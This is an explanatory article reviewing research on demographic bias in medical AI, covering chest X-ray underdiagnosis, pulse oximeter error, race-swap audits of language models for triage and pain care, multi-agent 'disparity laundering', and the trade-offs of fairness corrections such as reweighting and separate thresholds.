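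It isn't clear which of these causes matters most. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, an October 2026 review, found that 38% of the bias problems reported in the studies it covered concerned who was in the data and 19% concerned labels. These percentages reflect how often researchers reported each problem and don't measure how much it contributes to the gaps.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

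The best-known early evidence comes from *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), in which Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three public X-ray collections and on a combined set of 707,626 images. One label, "no finding", meant that the radiologist's report mentioned no disease. If a hospital used such a model to decide whom doctors should see first, a sick patient given this label could wait longer for care.

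The researchers therefore measured how often the models gave "no finding" to patients who did have a disease. In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three collections for which they had patients' race, this happened more often to Black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The models also missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. In another collection, they instead missed disease more often in men and in people over 80, but its test set had only 37 healthy images from people over 80.

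The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, whereas bad labels or blurry images could have caused more errors of every kind. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues therefore concluded that the models were selectively classifying patients in those groups as healthy.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker of Imperial College London disputed this reading in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning* (2022). They pointed out that a single threshold can produce the same pattern when groups differ in age and health. Younger patients are more often healthy, so a well-calibrated model gives them a higher chance of "no finding", including those who are sick. With the same threshold for everyone, the model misses more of the sick younger patients than the sick older ones, and raises fewer false alarms about healthy younger patients. In one collection,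 "no finding" applied to 7% of White women over 40 and 21% of Black women under 40.

They also objected to the test data, which came from the same records as the training data and so contained the same mistakes. A model that repeated the radiologists' mistakes would therefore score better than one that found the disease they had overlooked. The labels were also noisy. When researchers compared the software's "no finding" labels with those of radiologists, the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, was 0.76 out of 1.

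### Matching the patients before comparing them

The Imperial team tested their explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). They trained models on MIMIC-CXR and on CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and set each threshold so that 20% of all scans with disease got the "no finding" label. They then drew new test samples in which the racial groups had equal numbers of scans and similar ages and rates of disease. The table compares the original and matched samples. Pleural effusion is a buildup of fluid around the lungs.

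| Measure | Test sample | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease labeled "no finding", MIMIC-CXR | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | Matched | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Disease labeled "no finding", CheXpert | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | Matched | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Effusions detected, MIMIC-CXR | Original | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| | Matched | 85% | 82% | 80% |
| Effusions detected, CheXpert | Original | 77% | 78% | 71% |
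| | Matched | 78% | 80% | 72% |

Matching removed most of the Black–White gap for "no finding", which supports the critics, but the gap for effusion stayed at 5 points in one collection and 6 in the other. The models also produced fewer false alarms about effusion in Black patients, so a lower threshold for Black patients would find more cases but produce more false alarms.

The matching relies on the recorded labels being correct. In MIMIC-CXR, 38% of Black patients' scans and 29% of White patients' scans had the "no finding" label. If part of that difference is due to radiologists overlooking disease in Black patients, matching on the label would hide some of the bias the researchers were looking for. The unadjusted gap also still matters to patients, whatever its cause, because at this threshold the model would miss disease in 25% of Black patients' abnormal scans.

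### Reading race from an image

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reported that ordinary image models can learn to identify a patient's self-reported race from a scan, which radiologists can't reliably do. Most later papers cite the 2022 version in The Lancet Digital Health, whose first author is Judy Gichoya.

The table shows how well the models distinguished Black patients from others.

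| Type of image | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, same hospital as the training data | 0.95–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray, different hospital | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT scan, same source as the training data | 0.92–0.96 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.92 |
| Hand X-ray | 0.91 |
| Mammogram | 0.82–0.84 |

The researchers tested several simple explanations for how the models identified race, and none was sufficient. Predicting race from body mass index alone gave an AUC of at most 0.55, and predicting it from the diseases recorded for each patient gave at most 0.61. When the researchers removed bone density information from the chest X-rays, the models' AUC was still at least 0.94. The models could also identify race from cropped and degraded images.

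A model could use race as a shortcut without anyone noticing, because a radiologist can't tell a patient's race from the same scan. To test whether disease models contain information about race, the researchers took a model trained to detect disease, froze all but its last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86.

Glocker and colleagues explain why this doesn't prove that the diagnosis uses race. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines them into a prediction. In the invented example below, the disease score is the sum of two features, and the difference between them reveals race.

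| Patient | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum (disease score) | Difference (shows race) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, sick | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Black, sick | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| White, healthy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Black, healthy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A new last layer that subtracts the features would identify everyone's race, but the disease model adds them and gives Black and White patients in the same health the same score. Predicting race from the features therefore doesn't show whether the diagnosis uses race, though a new layer's complete failure to predict it would be good evidence that the diagnosis doesn't.

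*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* describes a method that compares models that encode an attribute to different degrees. If the models that encode it more strongly also treat groups less equally, a shortcut becomes a more likely explanation.

### Large image models in 2025 and 2026

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model that they train on many images for general use and then adapt to particular tasks. One kind learns by matching X-rays with their written reports, so it doesn't need disease labels. It can still learn radiologists' errors from those reports.

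Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested a vision-language foundation model called CheXzero. On 666 Stanford X-rays, it detected several conditions about as well as, or better than, three radiologists. But its rate of missed disease varied more between demographic groups than the radiologists' did. In the much larger MIMIC-CXR collection, it wrongly reported "no finding" more often for Black patients, and more often still for Black women.

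The comparison with radiologists is valuable because the model and the radiologists read the same images. But the paper's P values, some below 10^−200, greatly overstate how much 666 images can show about race. Black patients make up about 5% of the full Stanford collection. If the test images have the same makeup, only about 36 are of Black patients, and even fewer of those show any given disease.

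Yang and colleagues also found that CheXzero's features predicted whether a patient was Black with an AUC of 0.78, while radiologists did little better than guess. They suggested that this could explain the missed disease. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested that idea more directly, using 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images and nine foundation models, including CheXzero. They used linear regression to estimate the part of each model's features that went with race, subtracted it, and trained the disease classifier again. They defined the classifier's dependence on race as

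dependence = AUC with original features − AUC after removing race

Six of the models had not been trained on MIMIC-CXR images. Their features distinguished Black from White patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing race from the features lowered the AUC for detecting disease by only 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to predict from the features, yet removing it lowered the AUC by 0.018, twelve times as much. This makes sense because heart failure causes visible changes, such as fluid in the lungs, that are among the findings the models detect.

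In the same six models, the gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest AUCs barely changed, averaging 0.071 before the researchers removed race and 0.070 afterward. This gap is always positive, even when chance decides which group comes last. Averaged over all the findings, the groups' AUCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767, so the models did not consistently rank patients less accurately in one group.

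These results make it less likely that chest X-ray models simply detect a patient's race and adjust the diagnosis, but they don't rule out a more complicated use of race. After the subtraction, a more flexible model could still recover race with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues also kept the foundation models frozen. Developers often retrain these models before use, and retraining could change which features affect the diagnosis.

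Removing race from a model's features therefore may not close a gap. Lab Manager, covering a 2024 study, reported that training methods designed to close gaps worked best on patients from the same hospital as the training data, and that the gaps reappeared when researchers tried the models elsewhere.

### A tool for finding shortcuts before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, built G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), which handled only images, to text and tables. News outlets covered the tool in July 2026, including iAfrica in *Johns Hopkins-FDA Team Builds Tool to Catch Hidden Bias in Medical AI* (Whitehead,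 2026).

G-AUDIT gives two scores to each recorded attribute, such as a patient's sex or the year of a scan. Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Y is the label, A is the attribute, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the ruler example, suppose half the images are malignant. The uncertainty about each image is then 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Once you know whether there is a ruler, you can guess the diagnosis with 90% accuracy, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The ruler's utility is therefore 0.53 bits. (G-AUDIT also adjusts its scores for chance and the number of categories, so they aren't in bits.)

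Detectability measures whether a model could find the attribute in the image. The tool trains a separate model to predict the attribute and compares its predictions with the true values. It also guards against this model recognizing the disease and inferring the attribute from that. An attribute is a possible shortcut only if both scores are high, because a model can't use an attribute it can't detect, and using one unrelated to the label wouldn't improve its predictions.

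Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin images that developers use to train models to recognize cancer.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

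The year and the original image dimensions are probably proxies for the camera or clinic. Both were highly detectable even though the researchers had resized all the images to the same size, so the images must retain other traces of their source.

Utility scores of 0.05 look small, so the researchers estimated how much harm such a shortcut could do. They trained a model on images with an artificial mark that was as closely related to the diagnosis as the real attributes were. They tested it on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis, and the model's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a real clinic's camera would rarely be so misleading.

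Drenkow and colleagues also examined 5,201 passages from medical records that researchers had labeled for stigmatizing language about patients. For two of the three types of language, the doctor's specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. But about 95% of the pediatric patients in those records were Black, so a model that used specialty as a shortcut could still work differently for Black patients.

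G-AUDIT can only check attributes that someone recorded, so it would miss the rulers unless the data listed them. It also can't tell a shortcut from a legitimate clue, such as age, which may help predict cancer because older people get it more often. An expert has to decide which it is, and a later test has to show whether the finished model uses the attribute. Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* describes AEquity, another tool for finding bias in data sets. Its developers demonstrated it on chest X-rays.

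### Skin images

Skin color scored zero in the table because it gave a model almost no information about which growths were malignant. A collection with very few dark-skinned patients could get the same score, so the zero doesn't show that models trained on those images work well on dark skin. In a 2022 study in Science Advances, Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested three skin models on images with diagnoses confirmed by lab tests of tissue samples. The models' AUCs were 0.61 to 0.72 on the lightest skin and 0.50 to 0.57 on the darkest, where one model was no better than guessing. Doctors were also less accurate on dark skin in a 2024 experiment by Matthew Groh and colleagues in Nature Medicine, by about 4 percentage points for both dermatologists and primary care doctors. An AI assistant made both groups more accurate overall but widened the gap among primary care doctors by about 5 points.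 *Fairness or Fallacy?*, an October 2026 review by Mudassir, Khan and colleagues, reports that some models still detect tumors more accurately on lighter skin.

### Pulse oximeters

A sensor can introduce a racial gap before any model processes the data. A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's hemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger and measures how much comes out the other side. Hemoglobin carrying oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared light than hemoglobin without it.

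Skin and bone absorb a nearly constant amount of light, but the arteries swell with each heartbeat, so the light that gets through rises and falls with the pulse. The device calculates

R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

and converts R to a saturation. Manufacturers work out the conversion by testing volunteers who breathe air with less oxygen than usual. A common textbook approximation is

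saturation = 110 − 25R

Dividing by the steady signal doesn't completely cancel out the effect of skin color, although in theory it should. Melanin, the main pigment in skin, absorbs more red light than infrared, and it can distort the signal in ways the formula doesn't capture. If a patient's true saturation is 88%, R should be 0.88. If dark skin lowered R to 0.72, the device would show 92%, and a dangerously low level would look acceptable. A conversion based mostly on light-skinned volunteers wouldn't correct this error.

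In a December 2020 study in the New England Journal of Medicine, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with laboratory tests of arterial blood, taken within ten minutes of each other. The next table shows how often the true saturation was below 88% when the oximeter read 92% to 96%, a range doctors often consider safe.

| Patients | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan Hospital | 3.6% | 11.7% |
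| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals | 6.2% | 17.0% |

The oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. The researchers used recorded race rather than measured skin color, and doctors tend to order the blood test for patients they are worried about, so the rates may not apply to everyone who wears an oximeter. In a later study of COVID-19 patients, by Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2022, oximeters missed low oxygen at least once in 28.5% of Black patients and 17.2% of White patients who had both an oximeter reading and a blood test.

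Suppose a hospital's warning system receives 1,000 oximeter readings between 92% and 96% from Black patients and 1,000 from White patients. At the Michigan rates, about 117 of the Black patients' readings and 36 of the White patients' would come from people whose oxygen was actually low. Adding race to the model could correct the average error, but doctors would still need a blood test or a better sensor to identify which patients had low oxygen.

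The FDA's 2013 guidance asked manufacturers to test an oximeter on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. In January 2025 the agency published a draft that would raise the minimum to 150 people and call for a wider range of skin tones, with at least a quarter of participants having dark skin. The draft covers oximeters for medical use but not the wellness devices that many people buy for themselves. FDA guidance is a recommendation, so manufacturers would not be legally required to follow even a final version.

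## Language models and a patient's stated race

The usual test for racial bias in a language model's medical advice is called a descriptor swap. A researcher takes a case that begins "A 47-year-old male presents to the emergency department" and makes two copies, identical except that one adds "White" and the other adds "Black". The researcher runs each copy through the model many times, then compares the urgency ratings and the recommended tests and treatments.

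Because the copies differ by only one word, that word must have caused any consistent difference in the answers. Hospital records give less clear evidence of cause, because the Black and White patients in them differ in many other ways. But a swap can't show which of two answers is right. It also can't show that anyone was harmed, because nobody treats a patient based on the answers.

### Separating race from randomness

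Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same case differently each time. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a model ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything, and pairs of its answers to the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for whether to move a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If changing a patient's stated race changes 8% of a model's answers, the difference may be only this random variation.

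Suppose a model admits the White version of a patient with probability w and the Black version with probability b. Two answers to the White version disagree with probability 2w(1 − w), which is the noise for that version, and the noise for the Black version is 2b(1 − b). The chance that a swap changes the answer is

flip rate = average noise of the two versions + (b − w)²

If w is 50% and b is 60%, the average noise is 49% and the flip rate is 50%. A real effect of 10 percentage points therefore raises the flip rate only one point above the average noise.

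The direction of the changes is more informative. In this example, the model admits only the Black version in 30% of pairs and only the White version in 20%. If race had no effect, the two figures would be equal.

### Early tests

In 2023, Omiye and colleagues found that four commercial models repeated debunked claims about race in medicine. Other early studies found that GPT-4 wrote stereotyped patient descriptions, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. Developers have since replaced these models.

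Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the largest early swap test in Nature Medicine in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations more often for patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labeled as having high incomes.

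*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that some LGBTQIA+ groups got mental health recommendations about six to seven times as often as other patients. That figure is not an estimate of the effect of race. Omar and colleagues also changed the prompt, which reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

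### Five models working in teams

Some newer medical systems have several copies of a model discuss a case, in the hope that the group will correct individual mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether this also corrects racial differences. They took 120 cases from real emergency department records and wrote five versions of each, with the patient described as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, or with no race stated.

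They used five models that anyone can download: Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.1, MedGemma, Phi-4 and Llama 3.3. Each model chose a triage level from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). It also decided on tests, scans, admission, pain relief and a mental health referral.

Before any discussion, swapping Black for White changed the triage level in 6% to 11% of each model's 1,440 comparisons. Each comparison used the median answer from five copies of the model.

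| Model | Comparisons that changed | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 7.3% | 80 | 25 |
| Mistral | 10.6% | 127 | 26 |
| MedGemma | 8.1% | 93 | 24 |
| Phi-4 | 6.2% | 63 | 26 |
| Llama | 7.6% | 99 | 11 |

Some of these changes are probably noise, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often the models gave different answers when the same case was repeated without changes. But with noise alone, each version would get the more urgent answer about equally often, and the Black version got it in 80% of the changes. A few borderline cases could still account for many of the changes, because each model answered the same 120 cases 12 times.

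The researchers then put five copies of a model in a team. After answering alone, the copies revised their answers over two rounds of discussion, in one of four arrangements:

- In the shared pool, every copy read the answers of the other four.
- In the ring, each copy read the answers of its two neighbors.
- In the chain, each copy read only the answer of the copy before it.
- In the hub, one copy read the answers of the other four, which read only its answer.

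The model then read the case again, along with the five revised answers, and made the team's decision.

The Black version got more urgent triage on average in all 20 combinations of model and arrangement. Wang and colleagues ran each combination three times, and the Black version's average triage was more urgent in 57 of the 60 runs, with no gap in the other three. Discussion widened the gap in 12 combinations, narrowed it in seven and left it unchanged in one, and no arrangement was best for every model.

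The average gaps in the teams' decisions were small, from 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 is the same as moving one patient in 20 up one level. The Hispanic and Asian versions also got more urgent triage than the White version in nearly every combination. A team with one copy of each of the five models still gave the Black version more urgent triage in all three runs, by an average of 0.017 of a level.

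### How agreement hides the difference

One case was a 47-year-old man with a history of sudden cardiac arrest who had a fever two days after a medical procedure. The table shows the triage levels from five copies of Qwen3 in a shared pool.

| Copy | White version, alone | White version, after discussion | Black version, alone | Black version, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
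| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Two copies at first gave the Black version the same level as the White version, but they switched to the majority's level after one round. A doctor would see all five copies agreeing on level 2 in the Black patient's record and on level 3 in the White patient's. Either decision might look reasonable on its own, and the difference appears only when someone compares the two. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering".

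At the final step, they tried instructing the model to ignore race and, separately, removing race from the case description. Neither fix changed any gap by more than about 0.02. Removing race at that step had little effect because the five answers already reflected it.

They also told every copy and the final step to recognize and set aside stereotypes. This widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Phi-4's average gap more than doubled, from 0.033 to 0.078.

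Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem either. In a separate run, Wang and colleagues asked two of the models to explain every answer. The teams' triage decisions differed by race in 62 of 720 pairs, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

### Showing the team every version

The proposed remedy gives each of the five copies a different version of the patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and no stated race. The final step uses their answers along with a description of the patient that leaves out race. In the shared pool, the gap between the copies that saw the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller than the gap in an ordinary team's decisions. In the chain, where the copies never see all the answers, the gap widened for three of the five models.

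These percentages measure how closely the copies came to agree, and they understate the effect on the final decision. The team gets the same five versions whatever the patient's actual race, so its decision can't depend on the stated race.

Removing race from every copy's text achieves the same thing more simply. Wang and colleagues tried this too, and it was about as accurate as the ordinary teams. They argue that their method would still be useful when a record contains indirect clues to race. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, because their versions differed only in the stated race.

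### Whether more urgent care is a benefit

Wang and colleagues do not count it as a benefit when a model recommends more urgent care for patients of one race, even if that race is Black. Such a model might seem to correct an injustice, since doctors in the United States often give Black patients less treatment for pain than White patients. Their main objection is that care should depend on what a patient needs, and only the stated race changed. Emergency departments also have limited staff and beds, so moving one patient forward can delay another, and unnecessary tests and admissions can harm the patient who gets them. If the model had favored White patients, Black patients would have borne the delays instead.

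In 60 of the cases, the models' triage levels matched the hospital's only 35% to 44% of the time, and the models usually rated patients as less urgent. Rating the Black version of a case as more urgent therefore brought it slightly closer to the hospital's level in four of the five models. The hospital's levels may also be biased. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) notes that studies have found racial disparities in the triage levels that staff assign.

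I think Wang and colleagues are right even if the hospital's urgency levels are correct. A model that underestimates urgency needs to be corrected for everyone, because raising the level only for patients described as Black would leave equally sick White patients waiting too long.

### Tests of products and models from 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how soon to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), using 60 cases written by doctors, each in 16 versions that varied race, sex and other details. Its advice was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a rate of such errors for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower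 than for White patients to 14 points higher.

In one case, a 23-year-old man had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The product failed to send him to the emergency department in four of eight answers when he was described as Black and in one of eight when he was described as White. This is the opposite of the pattern Wang and colleagues found, but with so few answers the difference could easily be due to chance.

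In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object that the test resembled an exam. The product had to choose one of four letters and couldn't ask questions, as it could in an ordinary conversation. Most swap tests also require answers in a fixed format, because free text is harder to compare.

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (November 2026), Young and Matthews are more precise about race. They tested 17 models, including Beam, an open model released in October 2026, and ran some of them with several settings. They used six cases of their own and 50 written by a doctor for an earlier study. Some versions of the cases stated the patient's race, and others gave only a name.

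None of the 1,386 comparisons between White men and other patients was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the doctor's 50 cases, the largest difference in a model's average pain rating was 0.17 points on a 10-point scale. Six differences were significant under a less strict correction, and all favored Black patients. Beam, for example, rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher than White men's. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black patients about 10 percentage points more often.

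The results for opioids are less certain than those for pain ratings. In more than half of the setups tested on the 50 cases, the model offered an opioid to White men at least 95% of the time, so it could hardly have offered one to other patients more often. The choice of model mattered far more than race in this test. One model recommended the higher dose for White men in 6% of its answers, and another did so in 93%.

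The choice of names can also mislead an auditor. One model rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's, but most of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other White man's name, Todd Walsh, got ratings similar to everyone else's. If Young and Matthews had used only Greg Baker as the White man's name, they might have reported a racial difference.

The pain and triage studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues also found only tiny differences in pain relief, at most 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 3. Young and Matthews found few differences in individual models, and those also favored Black patients. They suggest that safety training may teach models to be especially careful when a case states a patient's race, but they didn't test this.

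Neither study shows how the strongest models of late 2026 behave. Young and Matthews tested GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A hospital also can't assume that a more powerful model will be fairer. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* found that neither greater size nor medical training guaranteed less bias in the open models it tested for children's triage.

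### When a different answer is justified

A model that gives the same answer whatever the patient's race isn't always right. Race can be relevant if it says something about the patient's needs that the rest of the case doesn't:

P(need | case, Black) ≠ P(need | case, White)

Sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain, is more common among people with ancestors from regions where malaria was widespread. Suppose it causes 4% of cases of unexplained bone pain in Black patients and 0.1% in White patients, and that a blood test is worth doing if the chance is at least 1%. If a model is given two versions of a case that differ only in the patient's stated race, and it orders the test only for the Black patient, its choice is consistent with these invented probabilities.

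The difference might be justified, but some White patients have the disease too. A doctor could ask about family history or, if the test is cheap, offer it to everyone with such pain. The arguments about race in risk formulas apply here too.

This justification no longer applies once doctors know the diagnosis. One of Young and Matthews's cases was a 24-year-old with known sickle cell disease, whose pain was typical of earlier attacks and had lasted eight hours despite ibuprofen. Race adds no information about whether this patient has the disease, so it shouldn't affect how much pain relief the patient gets.

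Another of their cases was a 45-year-old who had fallen from a ladder and broken a thigh bone. The X-ray showed the break, and the patient moaned when moved. There is no good reason to treat this pain differently because of race. But in a 2016 experiment by Kelly Hoffman and colleagues, half of the White medical students and residents believed false claims about biological differences between Black and White people, and those participants rated a Black patient's pain lower. A fracture is a good test case because a model trained on medical writing could learn the same mistake.

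Young and Matthews repeated the main analysis of their own cases without the sickle cell patient, in case the disease's association with race had influenced the results. They reached the same conclusions.

Many cases are less clear, because an auditor who sees a difference in triage can often think of a disease that might explain it. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore list in advance the combinations of patient characteristic and decision where a difference could be medically defensible, and they don't count differences there as evidence of bias. Making the list first keeps auditors from inventing an excuse or an accusation after they see the results.

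Wang and colleagues did not sort their cases this way, so a few of the differences they found might be defensible, but there is little evidence for that in the models' explanations. Race appeared as a risk factor for disease in only eight of Mistral's explanations, none of them from a pair with different triage decisions.

### Whether doctors repeat a model's bias

These swap tests measured what the models recommended, but not whether a doctor would catch, ignore or follow a biased recommendation.

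The most direct evidence comes from *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with an older language model. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read descriptions of men in a mental health crisis and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. Without advice, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a deliberately biased model recommended what to do, both groups chose to call the police more often for Black or Muslim men.

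People's decisions remained unbiased when the same model only flagged a risk of violence and didn't recommend an action. Hospitals could use this finding when designing the screens doctors see, but the experiment used written cases, and a busy doctor might react differently.

A smaller experiment by Goh and colleagues, published in 2025, is more reassuring. Fifty doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain, either a White man or a Black woman, and could revise their decisions after consulting GPT-4. Their accuracy improved by 18 percentage points for the White man and 17 for the Black woman. But the researchers had not made GPT-4's advice biased, so the experiment doesn't show that doctors would resist biased advice.

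Products like ChatGPT Health give patients advice without a doctor to check it. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite evidence that people act on a language model's medical advice whether or not it is good.

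## Correcting a model without making care worse

Sometimes a model is unfair because its label is wrong or a race term distorts its predictions, and the developer should fix that first. But often the model is designed to predict the right outcome and predicts it less well for some patients. The developer can then change the data, the training objective or the threshold. Each change can narrow the gap by helping the group with worse results, but some can also narrow it by harming the other group.

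### Changing the data

The easiest remedy is to give a small group more weight in training. If a data set has 900 White patients and 100 Black patients, reweighting multiplies each Black patient's errors by nine, so the two groups have equal total weight. Resampling has nearly the same effect by using each Black patient's record nine times as often.

Neither method adds information. If five of the 100 Black patients have the wrong diagnosis on file, those mistakes also count nine times. The model may also become less accurate for White patients as it fits Black patients better.

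Collecting records from more Black patients adds information, but it takes time and money. The added records can help a lot. In the knee X-ray study, the network's predictions accounted for much more of the racial gap in pain when its training data included Black patients.

### Adding a penalty for unequal results

Training normally looks for the model with the smallest loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes. A developer can add a second term:

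total = loss + λR

R measures how unequally the model treats the groups, and λ sets how much weight R gets in the total. The invented example below compares three models, and the best by this measure is the one with the lowest total.

| Model | Loss | R | Total, λ = 0 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| More equal | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
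| Same score for everyone | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With no penalty for inequality, training selects the most accurate model. With a moderate penalty, it selects a more equal but slightly less accurate one. With a very large penalty, it selects a model that is perfectly equal but useless, because it gives every patient the same score.

The developer also has to choose what R measures. R can compare the groups' scores among all patients, which pushes the model toward independence, or only among patients with the same outcome, which pushes it toward separation. If the disease is more common in one group, comparing all patients penalizes the model for correctly giving that group higher scores.

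### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach ignores the average and minimizes the loss of whichever group has the largest:

minimize max(loss in group A, loss in group B)

Suppose one model makes errors for 10% of group A and 20% of group B, and another makes errors for 16% and 17%. Worst-group training would select the second model, because its higher group error rate is 17%, compared with 20% for the first. That choice raises group A's error rate by 6 points to lower group B's by 3. If group A is much larger, the second model makes far more errors in total.

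Harming group A never improves a model's score under this method, but the method doesn't prevent that harm either. A model with error rates of 20% for both groups scores the same as one with 10% for group A and 20% for group B. Training effort can also be wasted if group B's errors come from bad labels or blurry images, which more training can't fix.

### Using separate thresholds

A hospital can set separate thresholds for different groups without retraining the model. If the model flags patients who score above 10% but misses too many sick people in one group, the hospital can lower that group's threshold to 7%.

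A hospital that sets a different threshold for each racial group must know each patient's race when it uses the score, and it treats people with the same score differently. If the scores are calibrated within each group, two patients with an 8% risk could get different care, which is hard to justify. If the model underestimates one group's risk, a lower threshold for that group may treat equal risks more equally. These points do not settle whether separate thresholds are legal.

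### Two ways to reach equality

Levelling down means making groups equal by worsening results for one without improving them for another. Jackson, Mississippi, did this by closing its public swimming pools when a court ordered it to desegregate them.

This can happen in medicine through a small change in a threshold. Suppose a cancer screening model is used on two groups, each with 100 sick and 1,000 healthy people. Its sensitivity is 90% in group A and 80% in group B. The table shows three ways to make sensitivity equal. The numbers of false alarms are invented but plausible.

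| Change | Missed cancers, A | Missed cancers, B | False alarms, A | False alarms, B | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 230 |
| Raise A's threshold | 20 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 190 |
| Adjust both thresholds | 15 | 15 | 75 | 150 | 255 |
| Lower B's threshold | 10 | 10 | 100 | 200 | 320 |

Raising group A's threshold closes the gap by missing ten more cancers, and nobody in group B benefits. Lowering group B's threshold finds ten more cancers but sends 100 more healthy people for tests they don't need.

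A program that equalizes sensitivity and otherwise maximizes accuracy would select the first of these, because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each. A doctor would probably choose differently. In the table, lowering group B's threshold produces ten false alarms for each extra cancer found. If the hospital thinks that is worthwhile, it should lower the threshold. Otherwise, it should leave both thresholds alone and look for a better test, because changing thresholds can't make the model better at telling sick people from healthy ones.

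### Do common methods level down?

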